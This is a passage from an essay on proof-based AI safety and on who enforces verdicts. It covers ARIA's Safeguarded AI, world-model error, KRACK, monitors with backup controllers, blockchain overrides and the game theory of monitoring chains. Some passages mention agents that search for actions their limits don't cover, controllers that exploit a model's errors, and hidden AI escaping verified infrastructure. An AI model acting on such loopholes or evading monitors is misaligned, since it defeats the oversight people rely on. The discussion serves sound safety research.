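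This answer works well for rules of that kind, and people already benefit from it. Lahiri describes a system that has produced memory-safe programs for reading 20 standard network formats. Ammann cites an American defence project in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. For memory safety, premise 6's requirement that the rule be the right one is about as secure as anyone could ask.

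It is less convincing elsewhere. The 5,600 lines of definitions for the simple groups are public, but apparently nobody has checked them all. IronFleet's specification was public too, yet Fonseca and colleagues, who were looking for faults, admit that the missing guarantee was not obvious to them at first. Arguing in advance also helps only those who can influence the result. Residents of the district that always loses power could read the grid's specification and understand exactly why, but still be outvoted.

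Rules for powerful AI agents are harder still. People worry that such an agent might deceive its users, design a dangerous virus or help somebody seize power, but none of these has a generally accepted formal definition. Designers can instead set simpler limits, such as a budget, a list of permitted contacts or a cap on computation. A family can easily agree that its AI travel agent may spend at most 2,000 euros, partly because this limit covers so little. The agent could still do a lot of damage for less than that. An agent with aims of its own would have a strong reason to look for actions the limits don't cover.

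Getting countries to agree is also difficult. ARIA's programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement has become less likely, and the programme has turned to building tools and making society more resilient.

Designers could instead use laws, which already have some public authority. ARIA also funds Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI to work on AI that follows the law. Legislatures have at least debated and voted on the text. But they often deliberately use words like "reasonable" so that judges can apply them to cases nobody foresaw. A formal version would have to fix the meaning of "reasonable" before those cases arose, or send them to a judge, who is an agent with discretion.

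## Why a proof about the world depends on a model of it

Suppose everyone in the country with the power grid agrees on what counts as harm, whom the rule protects and how small ε must be. A proof that the AI controller meets the requirement still needs a description of the grid. The theorem about lean-zip concerned only strings of bytes, which Lean can define completely. But whether the lights stay on depends on the weather, ageing cables and what a million customers do when they get home, as well as on the controller.

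### Three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a framework for proofs of this kind. The group includes Tegmark, Omohundro and Ammann, and its lead author, David Dalrymple, was then running ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. A *Guaranteed Safe* AI system comes with a guarantee built from three parts:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. Given the present state and an action, it returns the probabilities of what could happen next, or a set of such probabilities.
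- The *safety specification* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each way the AI might behave in that model, such as the probability of a blackout.
- The *verifier* calculates that number or puts a limit on it. People may use the AI only if the result falls within a permitted range.

For the grid controller, the guarantee has the form

P_M(harm) ≤ ε

which means that in model M, the probability of harm is at most ε. Without a world model, a verifier could check only how the controller's outputs relate to its inputs. It could prove that the controller never orders two particular switches to close together, but not that the grid survives when it obeys.

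Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of the parts on three scales, by how much safety each version would provide if it worked. They don't insist on the strongest version of each part.

| Part | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the property holds in every possible world |
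| Safety specification (0–7) | 1: a panel of people judges the system | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: tests that would cover every possible input if they ran for ever | 10: a proven limit, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9, a proven limit whose proof can be any length, is enough if people understand the program that checks the proof. A single system can also mix levels, using a rigorous model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

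AI can help with all three parts, but more safely with some than with others. In the programme's 2024 thesis, Dalrymple planned to let strongly superhuman AI search for proofs, but to limit the AI that helped write world models to roughly human ability. Teams of people would audit the models, which he called a "root of trust" for the whole certificate. The caution makes sense because no program can check whether a model is subtly wrong about the world in the way that a proof checker can check a proof.

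### Adding the model's error

The harm people care about happens in the real grid, and a short calculation connects it to the proof. Let *d* be the largest difference between the probabilities that M and reality assign to any event, with the same controller running in both. Harm is one of those events, so its real probability can exceed its probability in M by at most *d*. Therefore

P(harm) ≤ ε + *d*

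Suppose the proof gives ε = 10⁻⁶, and the model is accurate to within *d* = 10⁻³.

| ε (from the proof) | *d* (error of the model) | Limit on the real probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 0.001001 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 0.001000001 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.000101 |

The first limit on the real risk is about one in a thousand, even though the risk proved within the model is at most about one in a million. Making the proof a thousand times stronger lowers the limit by about 0.1 percent, while making the model ten times more accurate lowers it by about 90 percent. The real risk may be well below the limit, since a model can also overestimate risk, but the proof can't show this.

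Nobody can prove how large *d* is. A proof starts from axioms, and the axioms here describe M. Proving that M is close to reality would require axioms that describe reality, and those would be another model with its own error. Even a model derived from the laws of physics relies on experiments to show that the laws are right and on measurements of the grid's state.

So the evidence for *d* has to come from observation, which is slow when the events that matter are rare. If a controller ran for 3,000 days (more than eight years) without a blackout, and the days were independent and alike, its operator could be about 95 percent confident that the daily risk was below one in a thousand. The same confidence in a risk below one in a million would take about 8,000 years without a blackout. A model lets engineers combine evidence from cables, weather records and old faults instead of waiting, but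 then they have to trust the way the model combines that evidence.

The future may also differ from the test period. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that has covered a million miles safely. If other drivers learn that such cars always give way and start driving more aggressively around them, the record becomes weaker evidence of future safety.

Changing the controller can also change *d*. Suppose M wrongly represents one old transformer as indestructible. A controller that rarely uses the transformer will do little damage. A controller trained until it passes the proof at the lowest cost may learn to overload the transformer constantly, because overloading it is free and safe in M. A system that searches harder for actions that pass is more likely to find the model's mistakes.

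### What the proofs of WPA2 covered

Most Wi-Fi networks came to rely on a protocol called WPA2. In WPA2, a *handshake* of four messages gives a phone and an access point a fresh secret key, and an encryption method uses that key to protect each packet of data. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) showed that the handshake produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker alters or replays messages, as Matthew Green explains in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017). Other researchers had proved that the encryption is secure as long as nobody uses the same counter value twice with the same key.

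In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven announced an attack that could expose the traffic anyway. They called it KRACK, for key reinstallation attack, and it has four steps:

1. The access point sends message 3 of the handshake. The phone installs the new key, sets its packet counter to zero and replies with message 4.
2. The attacker blocks message 4.
3. The access point assumes that message 3 was lost and sends it again.
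4. The phone installs the same key again and sets the counter back to zero, so it encrypts new packets with counter values it has already used.

A simplified example shows why repetition breaks the encryption. Suppose the key and counter together produce the digits 735, and the phone encrypts a message by adding them digit by digit and dropping any tens. The message 409 becomes 134. An attacker who can guess that message, perhaps because every connection begins the same way, subtracts it from 134 digit by digit and recovers 735. When the phone uses 735 again and sends 997, the attacker subtracts 735 and gets the second message, 262, without knowing the key.

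KRACK therefore contradicted neither proof. The key stayed secret, as the handshake proof concluded, and nobody could impersonate the phone or the access point during the handshake. But the model behind that proof did not include when a phone installs the key, so it could not show what happens when the phone installs it twice. The encryption proof assumed that counter values never repeat, and reinstalling the key during the handshake made them repeat. Green writes that people had examined each part closely, but apparently nobody had examined them together.

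Anyone who combined the two proofs used a model in which repeated counters had probability zero. With a skilled attacker in range, the real probability could be close to one. In that case, *d* in the calculation above would also be close to one, and ε + *d* would no longer be a useful bound.

The repair was also difficult. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) reports that the standard runs to more than 3,000 pages and that its mechanisms interact in ways that are hard to predict. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found new variants of the attack that got past both their own first countermeasures and a slightly different one the standards body had adopted. One variant exploited a power-saving feature that looked irrelevant to security.

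Cremers and colleagues then built a model that included repeated messages and the power-saving feature, and allowed the attacker to exploit repeated counters. Without the countermeasures, their model reproduced the attacks. With some of the later countermeasures, they proved that the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides. This is a success for formal methods, and the proof covers many attacks nobody has tried. But it came three years after KRACK, and they had learned from KRACK what a model needed to include.

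### Can anyone model enough of the world?

WPA2 is a human invention with written rules. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that it is much harder to prove things about nature. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and even if they did, nobody could gather accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Dickson finds it puzzling that researchers who want to verify AI have mostly dismissed limits that engineers have understood for decades.

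Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's essay that known physics already covers everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have well-tested models of fluids, materials and circuits. Another commenter answered that a person who knew only quantum theory, and had never seen water freeze, would have no idea how it behaves under pressure. Someone who agreed with Omohundro about the physics admitted that today's supercomputers seem able to simulate only about two of the particles in an atomic nucleus from first principles, while an oxygen nucleus has 16. The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. The laws may be complete, but engineers can rarely calculate from them, so they use approximations tested under particular conditions. These often work very well, but only experiments show where they fail.

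Omohundro's better reply is that engineers can design new programs and machines with a proof in mind, so nobody has to verify arbitrary ones. This also answers some of the theoretical objections. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the barriers are fundamental rather than practical, partly because even simplified forms of self-verification are computationally intractable. Such results usually concern the hardest cases, which a designer can try to avoid. But the reply doesn't cover things that engineers don't design, such as the weather and the human body.

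In biology, the difficulty of a proof depends on the exact claim. Dalrymple and colleagues list a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier goals, since this mostly requires comparing each order with a list. They also propose an AI that would verify that the risk of any harmful use of a sequence stays below some limit, which requires a model of how molecules cause disease. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that proposals of this second kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. AI may shorten that considerably, but it would need experiments as well as proofs.

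Dalrymple and colleagues answer more generally that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible too. This is a persuasive argument that such a model can exist. But a defender's model has to cover every plan that might work, which is harder than an attacker's task of finding one plan that works and adjusting it along the way.

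They also point out that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. KRACK supports this point. The assumption that counters never repeat was written down, so a phone could have checked it and refused to send a packet that violated it.

### Sets of models, monitors and backups

Modellers can describe a set of possible behaviours, rather than predict everything exactly, and require the proof to hold for all of them. Then *d* becomes the distance between reality and the closest model in the set, which is zero if the set contains the true one.

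Imagine a driverless car approaching a pedestrian who stands 2 metres from its path. The car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so from a speed of *v* it takes *v*/8 seconds to stop. A pedestrian who moves at *u* metres per second reaches the car's path after 2/*u* seconds. If the car brakes as soon as the pedestrian moves, it will have stopped in time provided that

*v* ≤ 16/*u*

Somebody has to choose the highest *u* in the set, although nobody has to predict whether the pedestrian will step out. If pedestrians move at up to 2 metres per second, the car may travel at 8 metres per second, or about 29 kilometres an hour. It must slow to 14 kilometres an hour to allow for a child running at 4 metres per second, and to less than 6 to allow for an Olympic sprinter. A set that included every possibility would make the car very safe but useless.

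Another defence is to watch for signs that the model is wrong. A monitor compares the model's predictions with the sensor readings, and if they differ too much, a simpler backup controller takes over. The backup is needed because some systems, such as a car on a motorway, can't safely just switch off. The 2024 thesis describes one design in which a fast verifier checks, before every action the main controller takes, that the backup could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes control, and the previous check has already shown that it can bring the system to safety from its current state.

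This design is attractive because the proof only has to cover the backup and the checks, so the main controller can be as complicated as its makers like. But "could still bring the system to a safe state" is a claim about the world, so the verifier also needs a model of the world, though that model can be more cautious.

The monitor also needs a threshold. Suppose it compares predicted with actual electricity demand once a second, and the ordinary errors are independent and follow a bell curve. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off about 230 times a day when nothing was wrong. At five, false alarms would come about once every 20 days, but a real error would have to be larger to trigger the alarm. The right setting depends on how much harm is done by using the backup unnecessarily and by missing a real fault.

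A shorter guarantee is easier to keep. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a proof that covers *n* steps, in a model whose chance of being wrong is at most δ at each step. The AI then meets the specification in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − δ)ⁿ

If δ is one in a million and the controller acts once a second, this comes to 92 percent for a day but only about 7 percent for 30 days. They suggest letting the AI run for a limited time, then moving it to a safe state unless it passes verification again. Renewal helps only if somebody has checked in the meantime that the model still fits. Otherwise the errors keep adding up.

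All these defences work best against accidents inside a known system. An adversary may act somewhere the model doesn't cover. A commenter on Dickson's essay accepts that someone could prove a program free of certain faults, but asks how anyone could prove that its innocent-looking messages will never trigger an unknown bug in an old database server elsewhere on the internet. The proof would need a description of every system the program might reach. Omohundro would instead verify the servers, so that no visitor could harm them. That seems right for the servers people replace, but it leaves the old ones exposed until they are replaced.

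It also leaves out any AI that works elsewhere. Another commenter imagined an AI that builds its own equipment underground or in space, and Omohundro agreed that hidden AI could be a huge problem. The designs he has in mind for a peaceful future require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that happens to be the most dangerous.

### How ARIA changed course

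Restricting proofs to narrow, well-understood domains avoids many of these difficulties, and Dalrymple planned to start that way. In the 2024 thesis, he looked for applications where scientists broadly agreed on how the system worked and could measure it in detail, and where small differences in starting conditions did not swamp their predictions. Balancing a power grid was a leading candidate. The main obstacle was supposed to be the system's many moving parts, a difficulty that more computing power can overcome.

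The programme's three tracks were to build languages and tools for models and proofs, adapt machine learning to use them, and apply the results. In November 2025 Dalrymple stopped the selection of a team for the main machine-learning project shortly before applications closed. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the latest AI models had all been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the project was meant to develop, and he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

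The 2026 thesis confirms the cancellation. Ammann, who now directs the programme, moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning into the tools. The applications now begin with cybersecurity, and power grids and other physical systems are to follow as the tools mature. Ammann gives two reasons for this order. AI is making cyberattacks more dangerous, and it could also remove the main obstacle to verified software, which is that the work needed for a proof has grown too fast as systems get larger. Dalrymple had also said that results come faster in information technology. His first idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

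Neither of them says that the physical world proved too hard to model, so the change should not be read as conceding Dickson's point. It moves the first applications to where *d* is likely to be smallest, because a firewall deals mainly with packets of data that its designers can describe bit by bit. For climate, epidemics and the economy, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A proof could then show that the parts of a climate model are consistent with one another, but not that the model describes the climate correctly.

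This matters more as proofs become easier to produce. In the exchange with Dickson, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, and AI has since gone well beyond that. AI can therefore make ε very small with little effort. The same progress will help people write better models, but the measurements that test a model still take time.

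### How much evidence is enough

Dalrymple and colleagues want society to deliberate about the specification, and they mostly leave the world model to experts. This division is natural if the specification is about values and the model is about facts. The philosopher Richard Rudner challenged that separation of facts from values in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*.

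Let *q* be the probability that a model is badly wrong, *B* the benefit of relying on it if it is right, and *C* the cost of relying on it if it is wrong. Relying on it is worthwhile on average if (1 − *q*)*B* is greater than *qC*, which means that

*q* < *B*/(*B* + *C*)

If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good, *q* must be below 10 percent. If it does 999 times as much, *q* must be below 0.1 percent. A model with a 1 percent chance of being badly wrong would therefore be good enough for a warehouse robot with the first ratio but not for a power grid with the second, even though the evidence for the model is equally strong.

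Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. On this view, the modellers would state *q*, and the public or its representatives would supply *B* and *C*. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct.

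Jeffrey's division of labour still seems worth attempting, because it stops engineers from hiding a choice about risk inside a technical report. But it can't be complete, since modellers make hundreds of small decisions before they have any probability to report, such as which old faults to count, which rare weather to leave out and when to stop testing. They can't refer all of these to the public, and a team with a deadline may settle many of them by judging which errors would be acceptable.

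The choice therefore combines fact and value judgement in varying proportions. Nobody's values should affect the figure used for a car's braking distance, but setting a top speed for the pedestrians in the model does involve a value judgement. Two engineers can agree that one child in a thousand runs faster than 4 metres per second and still disagree about whether every car should slow down for that child.

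## From a verdict to a consequence

Suppose the engineers settle how fast a child can run, and a carmaker's software then fails the proof. The checker rejects the software, but the carmaker pays no fine and can still sell the cars unless something blocks the sale or somebody objects. Premise 4 is that a verdict can take effect without an agent to carry it out. That looked convincing for deposits that software already controls, but most rules aren't backed by a deposit.

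### A car park with two exits

A *gate* blocks an action unless there is a valid proof, while a *sanction* allows the action and penalises the agent afterwards. A computer that runs only proved code is a gate, and so is a vending machine. A speeding fine is a sanction, because after the offence somebody has to identify the driver, send the bill and collect the money.

The spikes at Hurwicz's parking exit come close to being a gate, since few drivers will cross them. But if the car park has a second way out, over a strip of grass, drivers who want to avoid the barrier will use that, even though the spikes still work. The owner can fence the grass, which works until somebody finds another gap. Or the owner can photograph cars on the grass and bill the drivers, but that is a sanction, so it again requires the clerk, the court and the bailiff.

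| Gate | A way round it | Who has to act then |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes at the exit | The grass | The owner, with a fence or a bill |
| A host that runs only proved code | Another computer | Whoever controls that computer |
| A guarantee processor on each AI chip | Chips without one | Governments that can find the chips and punish their owner |

A driver can face a sanction whichever exit they take, as long as somebody sees the car. Sanctions fail when the driver is out of reach or the harm is too great for any fine to put right. A gate is therefore better for a machine that could make a deadly virus, but only if nobody can get a similar machine without the gate.

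A gate without penalties also lets attackers try as many times as they like. If each bad proof has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting an unknown bug in the checker, an attacker who submits 10,000 of them has about a 63 percent chance of getting through. Requiring a deposit that is lost if the proof is rejected would discourage this, but people who made honest mistakes would lose their deposits too.

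Ammann writes in the 2026 thesis of ARIA's programme that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". Ammann's examples are a regulator who accepts a company's safety case and a team that builds on another team's verified component. Each has to believe that the proof is about the system in front of them. For AI, the gate would work only if many governments refused any powerful system that arrived without a proof. Ammann judges that early international agreement on such gatekeepers has become less likely, which means that systems without proofs will be able to bypass the gate for some time.

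### The override dilemma

Even a gate that nobody can bypass will sometimes stop a vehicle it should let through, such as an ambulance whose tires burst on the spikes. The owner could give an attendant a switch that lowers the spikes, but then the attendant can also lower them for a friend or for ten euros. Removing the switch prevents bribery but leaves no way to let the ambulance out.

The *override dilemma* is that anyone who can switch the mechanism off is a guardian, but if no one can, then no one can correct its errors or outdated rules. Whoever holds an update key has the same power over future verdicts, but an override can also undo a verdict that has already taken effect. The most famous override of this kind happened on Ethereum in 2016.

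### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In the spring of 2016, thousands of people invested about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, which was roughly a seventh of all the ether in existence. Members would vote on which projects to fund. The fund's terms gave the program's code priority over any description of it in words.

On 17 June an attacker began to drain the fund. When a member asked to leave, the program sent their share of the ether before reducing their balance. On Ethereum, a program that receives money can run its own code at that moment, and the attacker's program used this to request the same share again. It repeated this until it had taken about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million. The attacker forged no signatures, and every computer on the network computed the same result.

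The DAO's rules locked the money in a new fund for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue about it. People who wanted to reverse the theft said the members had meant to invest their money, not offer it to whoever found the bug. Ethereum was also planning to let ether holders validate transactions, and a thief with more than 4 percent of the currency would have had a large say in that.

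Opponents replied that the members had accepted the code as the contract. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker made this argument in legal terms, describing the ether as a legitimate reward for reading the code carefully. Opponents also pointed out that Ethereum's website had advertised applications that ran without interference from third parties, and they warned that if the developers could undo one transaction, courts and governments would ask them to undo others. Several leading developers were also curators of the DAO, so they were not neutral.

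The first plan was to have the network ignore any transaction that moved the stolen ether. The developers dropped it after researchers noticed that attackers could use this rule to make the network do large amounts of work without paying for it. The second plan was a *hard fork*, a change of rules that old versions of the software reject. An informal vote weighted by holdings was about 87 percent in favour, but the voters held less than 6 percent of all ether.

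The fork took effect on 20 July. The new software contained a single exception, which moved the DAO's ether to a program that returned it to the members and left other people's transactions unchanged. A minority kept running the old software, which did not reverse the theft, and their chain became Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had owned ether before the split, including the attacker, now owned coins on both chains, and the attacker kept the stolen coins on the old one. Although the minority had refused to override the theft, their chain could still be altered. In August 2020, attackers rented enough computing power to rewrite its recent history several times and spend the same coins twice.

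### Does software still need rulers?

Later that year, the sociologist Vili Lehdonvirta concluded in *The Blockchain Paradox* (2016) that any community that solves the problem of governance no longer needs a blockchain. A blockchain can enforce rules without a trusted institution, but people still have to make the rules and change them when circumstances change. Once a community trusts a body to do that, he argued, it might as well let the same body enforce the rules with ordinary technology.

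The DAO case supports the first half of this. The program enforced its rule perfectly, and people then decided that the rule was wrong. They had no agreed procedure for deciding, so developers, miners and currency exchanges improvised one.

The second half goes too far. It takes less trust to let people change a rule once, in public, than to let them apply it every day in private. Everyone could read the exception before it took effect, and the minority could leave with a full copy of the ledger and their own balances, which a bank's customers cannot do when they disagree with its decision. However, Lehdonvirta's argument gets stronger as the group that can change the rules gets smaller.

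### Who can press pause?

Cronos, a blockchain backed by the exchange Crypto.com, has such a group. *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* (Daodu, 2026) describes how an attacker on 30 August 2026 pushed the price of a rarely traded token up about a hundredfold, then used the token as collateral to borrow $120.4 million. The validators stopped the chain and restored it to the last block before the attack. This erased 10,961 blocks, or one hour and 54 minutes of everyone's transactions, including those unrelated to the theft. It recovered about $111.2 million, but another $9.19 million had already moved to other blockchains, which Cronos could not rewind.

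White explains in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* that the halt was fairly easy because Cronos has few validators and Crypto.com controls many of them. This concentration of control is therefore why Cronos users got most of the money back, and also why they have to trust Crypto.com.

Designers have tried options between this and no override. They can delay an override, require a large majority for it, or let people pause a transaction but not redirect the money. Delaying the override would have let the rest of the Cronos money escape. It may work better to delay the transaction instead, as the DAO's rules happened to do.

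Requiring a large majority involves the same trade-off as setting a high threshold for a key. Suppose a council has twelve members, and each has an 80 percent chance of being reachable within an hour. If nine must sign, the council can act within the hour about 79 percent of the time. If only seven must sign, it can do so 98 percent of the time, but seven dishonest members could then act without the others.

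Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions cheaply and relies on Ethereum for security, uses the nine-of-twelve rule. In April 2026 its Security Council froze 30,766 ether stolen from a service called Kelp DAO. The frozen ether was worth about $71.1 million, out of $292 million stolen in total, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Only a vote by holders of Arbitrum's token could release it.

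The technical account in Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) shows that the council had the power to redirect money as well as pause it. The council replaced a core program with a version that could impersonate any sender, used it to move the thief's ether to an address where nobody could spend it, and put the old program back, all in one step. In a reply, Robby Greenfield supported the action but pointed out that nothing limits this power to recovering stolen money. The council chose only to freeze the ether. A pause-only power would need a program that could only stop a payment, preferably for a fixed time, since an endless pause is as bad for the owner as a theft.

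The same council also repaired a program meant to restrain it. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), dated 24 May, describes a flaw in the *timelock*, which makes approved changes wait before they take effect. An inherited function could have given up the right that Arbitrum's governance uses to submit changes to the timelock. No money was at risk, but if nobody had been able to step in, a fault like this might have left the rules impossible to change.

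Opponents of the 2016 fork had predicted that a power to reverse transactions would attract orders to use it. On 1 May, the lawyer Charles Gerstein posted a restraining notice and three writs, issued under a New York court's authority, to Arbitrum's forum, according to The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit*. Gerstein's clients hold American judgments against North Korea, and investigators had attributed the theft to North Korean hackers. His clients, themselves victims of an earlier wrong, were now competing with the victims of the theft for the same ether, and no proof about the software could settle who should receive it.

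In October the council froze assets again after thieves broke into the exchange Binance. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that a vote on returning them passed the required 150 million tokens on 2 December. If the vote succeeded, a delay of at least 18 days would follow. The transfer was also subject to any legal restraints, and a court in Abu Dhabi had issued an injunction in November. This arrangement combines all the intermediate designs: a council that acts fast, voters who act slowly, a delay and a court. None of them is the final guardian, since the voters choose the council and the court can restrain both the council and the voters.

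### Guards in a circle

Mutual enforcement is the main alternative to ending the chain of guardians with a mechanical check. The guardians watch one another in a circle, so none of them is last. Hurwicz's example has three guards, one of whom also watches a treasure. The arrangement works if watching people is enough to make them truthful, but whether it is enough was the original question. The three guards could also agree to split the treasure.

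Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, doubts that a circle of guards would work, because each guard has some indirect control over their own watcher. A straight chain is no better if the guards are purely selfish and any two neighbours can make a deal. In the model, each guard investigates whether the previous one made a false accusation. A guard who discovers a lie can report it for a reward or hide it for a bribe. The reward must be at least as large as the fine the liar would pay, or the liar will outbid it. But a large reward tempts guards to invent accusations, so the fine for inventing one must be larger still, and the next reward must match that fine.

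The rewards therefore have to grow without limit. If an investigation costs 100 and uncovers a lie half the time, and no reward may exceed 1,000, the formula in Strulovici's proof makes rewards grow by at least 5.3 percent per guard from some point on. At that rate, a reward of 300 would pass the limit 24 guards later. Since everyone can foresee this, honest investigation fails all the way back to the first guard. Strulovici concludes that institutions need some people who behave ethically, which is close to Hurwicz's reliance on intervenors.

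Roger Myerson, who shared the 2007 prize with Hurwicz, has a different way to end the regress. *Fundamental theory of institutions* (Myerson, 2009) starts with how much an official must stand to lose in order to stay honest. The calculation is the same as for a validator's deposit, so suppose the official needs future rewards worth at least 400. But a ruler who has promised 400 can save the money by convicting the official on a false charge, then sell the office to somebody else.

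Suppose a ruler has two governors and can judge each one only in front of the other. If the ruler cheats one, the other stops believing they will get their own 400 and rebels or starts taking bribes. The governors together therefore watch the ruler who watches them. Myerson thinks this is why rulers throughout history have kept courts and councils, and why small groups with family or old school ties often hold power.

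The judgment can even require a lottery. Suppose a governor could gain 20 by rebelling, and the ruler must take away 5 after each crisis in the province to deter hidden misconduct. A governor with 27 in promised rewards would fall to 22 after one crisis. A second would leave 17, less than the 20 from rebelling. Myerson's solution is a trial in which the governor has an 88 percent chance of keeping the office with 25 in promised rewards and a 12 percent chance of losing everything, which averages 22. The ruler would always prefer dismissal, so the other governors must see that the odds were fair. A cryptographic commitment could help. If the ruler and the governor each seal a random number and then combine the two, neither can fix the result alone, and anybody can check it.

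In *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018), Kaushik Basu asks what a law adds to such a circle. A new law is only ink on paper, so if everyone ignored it, including the police and the judges, everyone would receive what they had received before. Herb Gintis, in a review quoted in *Do people know Kaushik Basu's theory of law as focal point?*, gives the example of a speed limit. The motorist slows down for fear of the officer, the officer writes tickets for fear of the captain, and the captain fears somebody else.

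If the captain holds elected office and the motorist votes, the chain of enforcement forms a loop. Suppose writing a ticket takes the officer 2 units of effort, and a reprimand would be as bad for the officer as 20 units. If the officer expects the captain to reprimand idle officers, writing tickets is better. If the captain expects no voter to care, the captain won't reprimand anyone, and the officer can avoid the 2 units of effort. Either pattern can sustain itself with the same people and the same burdens. On Basu's account, the law makes one of them a *focal point*, the outcome each person expects the others to expect. Myerson similarly argues that many different constitutions could hold in the same country, and that people obey the one they believe others will enforce.

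When somebody has to act on a proof checker's verdict, the verdict has no force of its own, like the laws Basu describes. A gate with spikes is different because it changes what a driver is able to do, whatever anybody believes. But people can remove the spikes, so the gate lasts only as long as people's beliefs lead them to leave the spikes in place.

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring, without a second monitor, even when monitoring takes effort and nobody else can see what the monitor saw. The contract gives the monitor something to find. Imagine a warehouse with an owner, a worker and a guard. On 5 percent of days, chosen at random, the owner secretly asks the worker to carry out a marked box. The guard receives 60 for each marked box the guard hands over, and the effort of a search is equivalent to losing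 2. Searching yields an average net gain of 0.05 × 60 − 2 = 1 a day, and not searching yields nothing, so the guard searches every day and would also catch a real theft.

An earlier version, *But who will monitor the monitor?* (2009), concluded that "nobody needs to monitor the monitor". But Strulovici notes that the owner and the worker can collude. An owner who is tired of paying 60 could tell the worker to hide the box well, or quietly stop the tests. The guard would then need some way to check on the owner. If the owner published a sealed commitment each morning that fixed whether there would be a test, and opened it each evening, the guard could at least see that the tests were real.

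### When one player is much stronger

All these arrangements assume that the players care enough about the future and that none can do without the others. Suppose three states each gain 10 a year from an agreement. A state that breaks it takes 30 that year, and the other two then exclude it for ever. If a state values next year's gains at a fraction δ of this year's, keeping the agreement is worth 10/(1 − δ), so the state complies when

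10/(1 − δ) ≥ 30

which means that δ must be at least two thirds. If cheating brings in 100, δ must be at least 0.9. A government that expects to lose office next year, or a company that thinks the first superintelligence will decide everything, may be much less patient than that.

Strength matters even more. If one of the states could earn 8 a year after its exclusion, δ would have to be at least 0.91. If it could earn 10 alone, it would not comply however patient it was, because it would lose nothing by being excluded. Similarly, the arrangement in Myerson's model collapses once rebellion offers a governor more than the ruler can credibly promise. The ruler can also be too strong. Myerson's governors can restrain the ruler only because the ruler needs them, and a ruler with a loyal army of machines might not.

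A mechanical gate has an advantage against a strong player because it stops strong and weak players equally well. But a strong player is also the one most able to break the chip, bribe its maker or build a way around the gate. Mutual enforcers can respond to that only if they act before the gap in power grows too wide.

### A verdict that everyone can check

Weaker players can still restrain a stronger one if they act together, but they have to agree on when to act. Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast model this problem in *What Is Law?* (2012) with one seller, two buyers and no state to punish the seller. Suppose the seller gains 15 by supplying poor goods, and each buyer's boycott costs the seller 10. The seller is then deterred only if both buyers boycott. But each buyer has a private view of what counts as poor goods, and a buyer who boycotts alone gives up useful purchases without deterring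 the seller.

The buyers therefore need a shared way to classify conduct as wrongful or acceptable. Hadfield and Weingast argue that this makes an order legal, even if private parties carry out the punishment. The classification has to be public, clear and stable, and somebody with recognised authority has to settle disputed cases. It must also be close enough to each buyer's own view that both are better off following it.

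A proof that anyone can recheck meets the first part of this description unusually well. Two buyers who run the same checker get the same answer, and each knows the other will get it too. Such a proof also removes the cause of Strulovici's endless chain, where every accusation needs another investigation because guards can invent accusations. Nobody can forge two conflicting votes signed with another validator's key, so the chain can stop at the first accuser.

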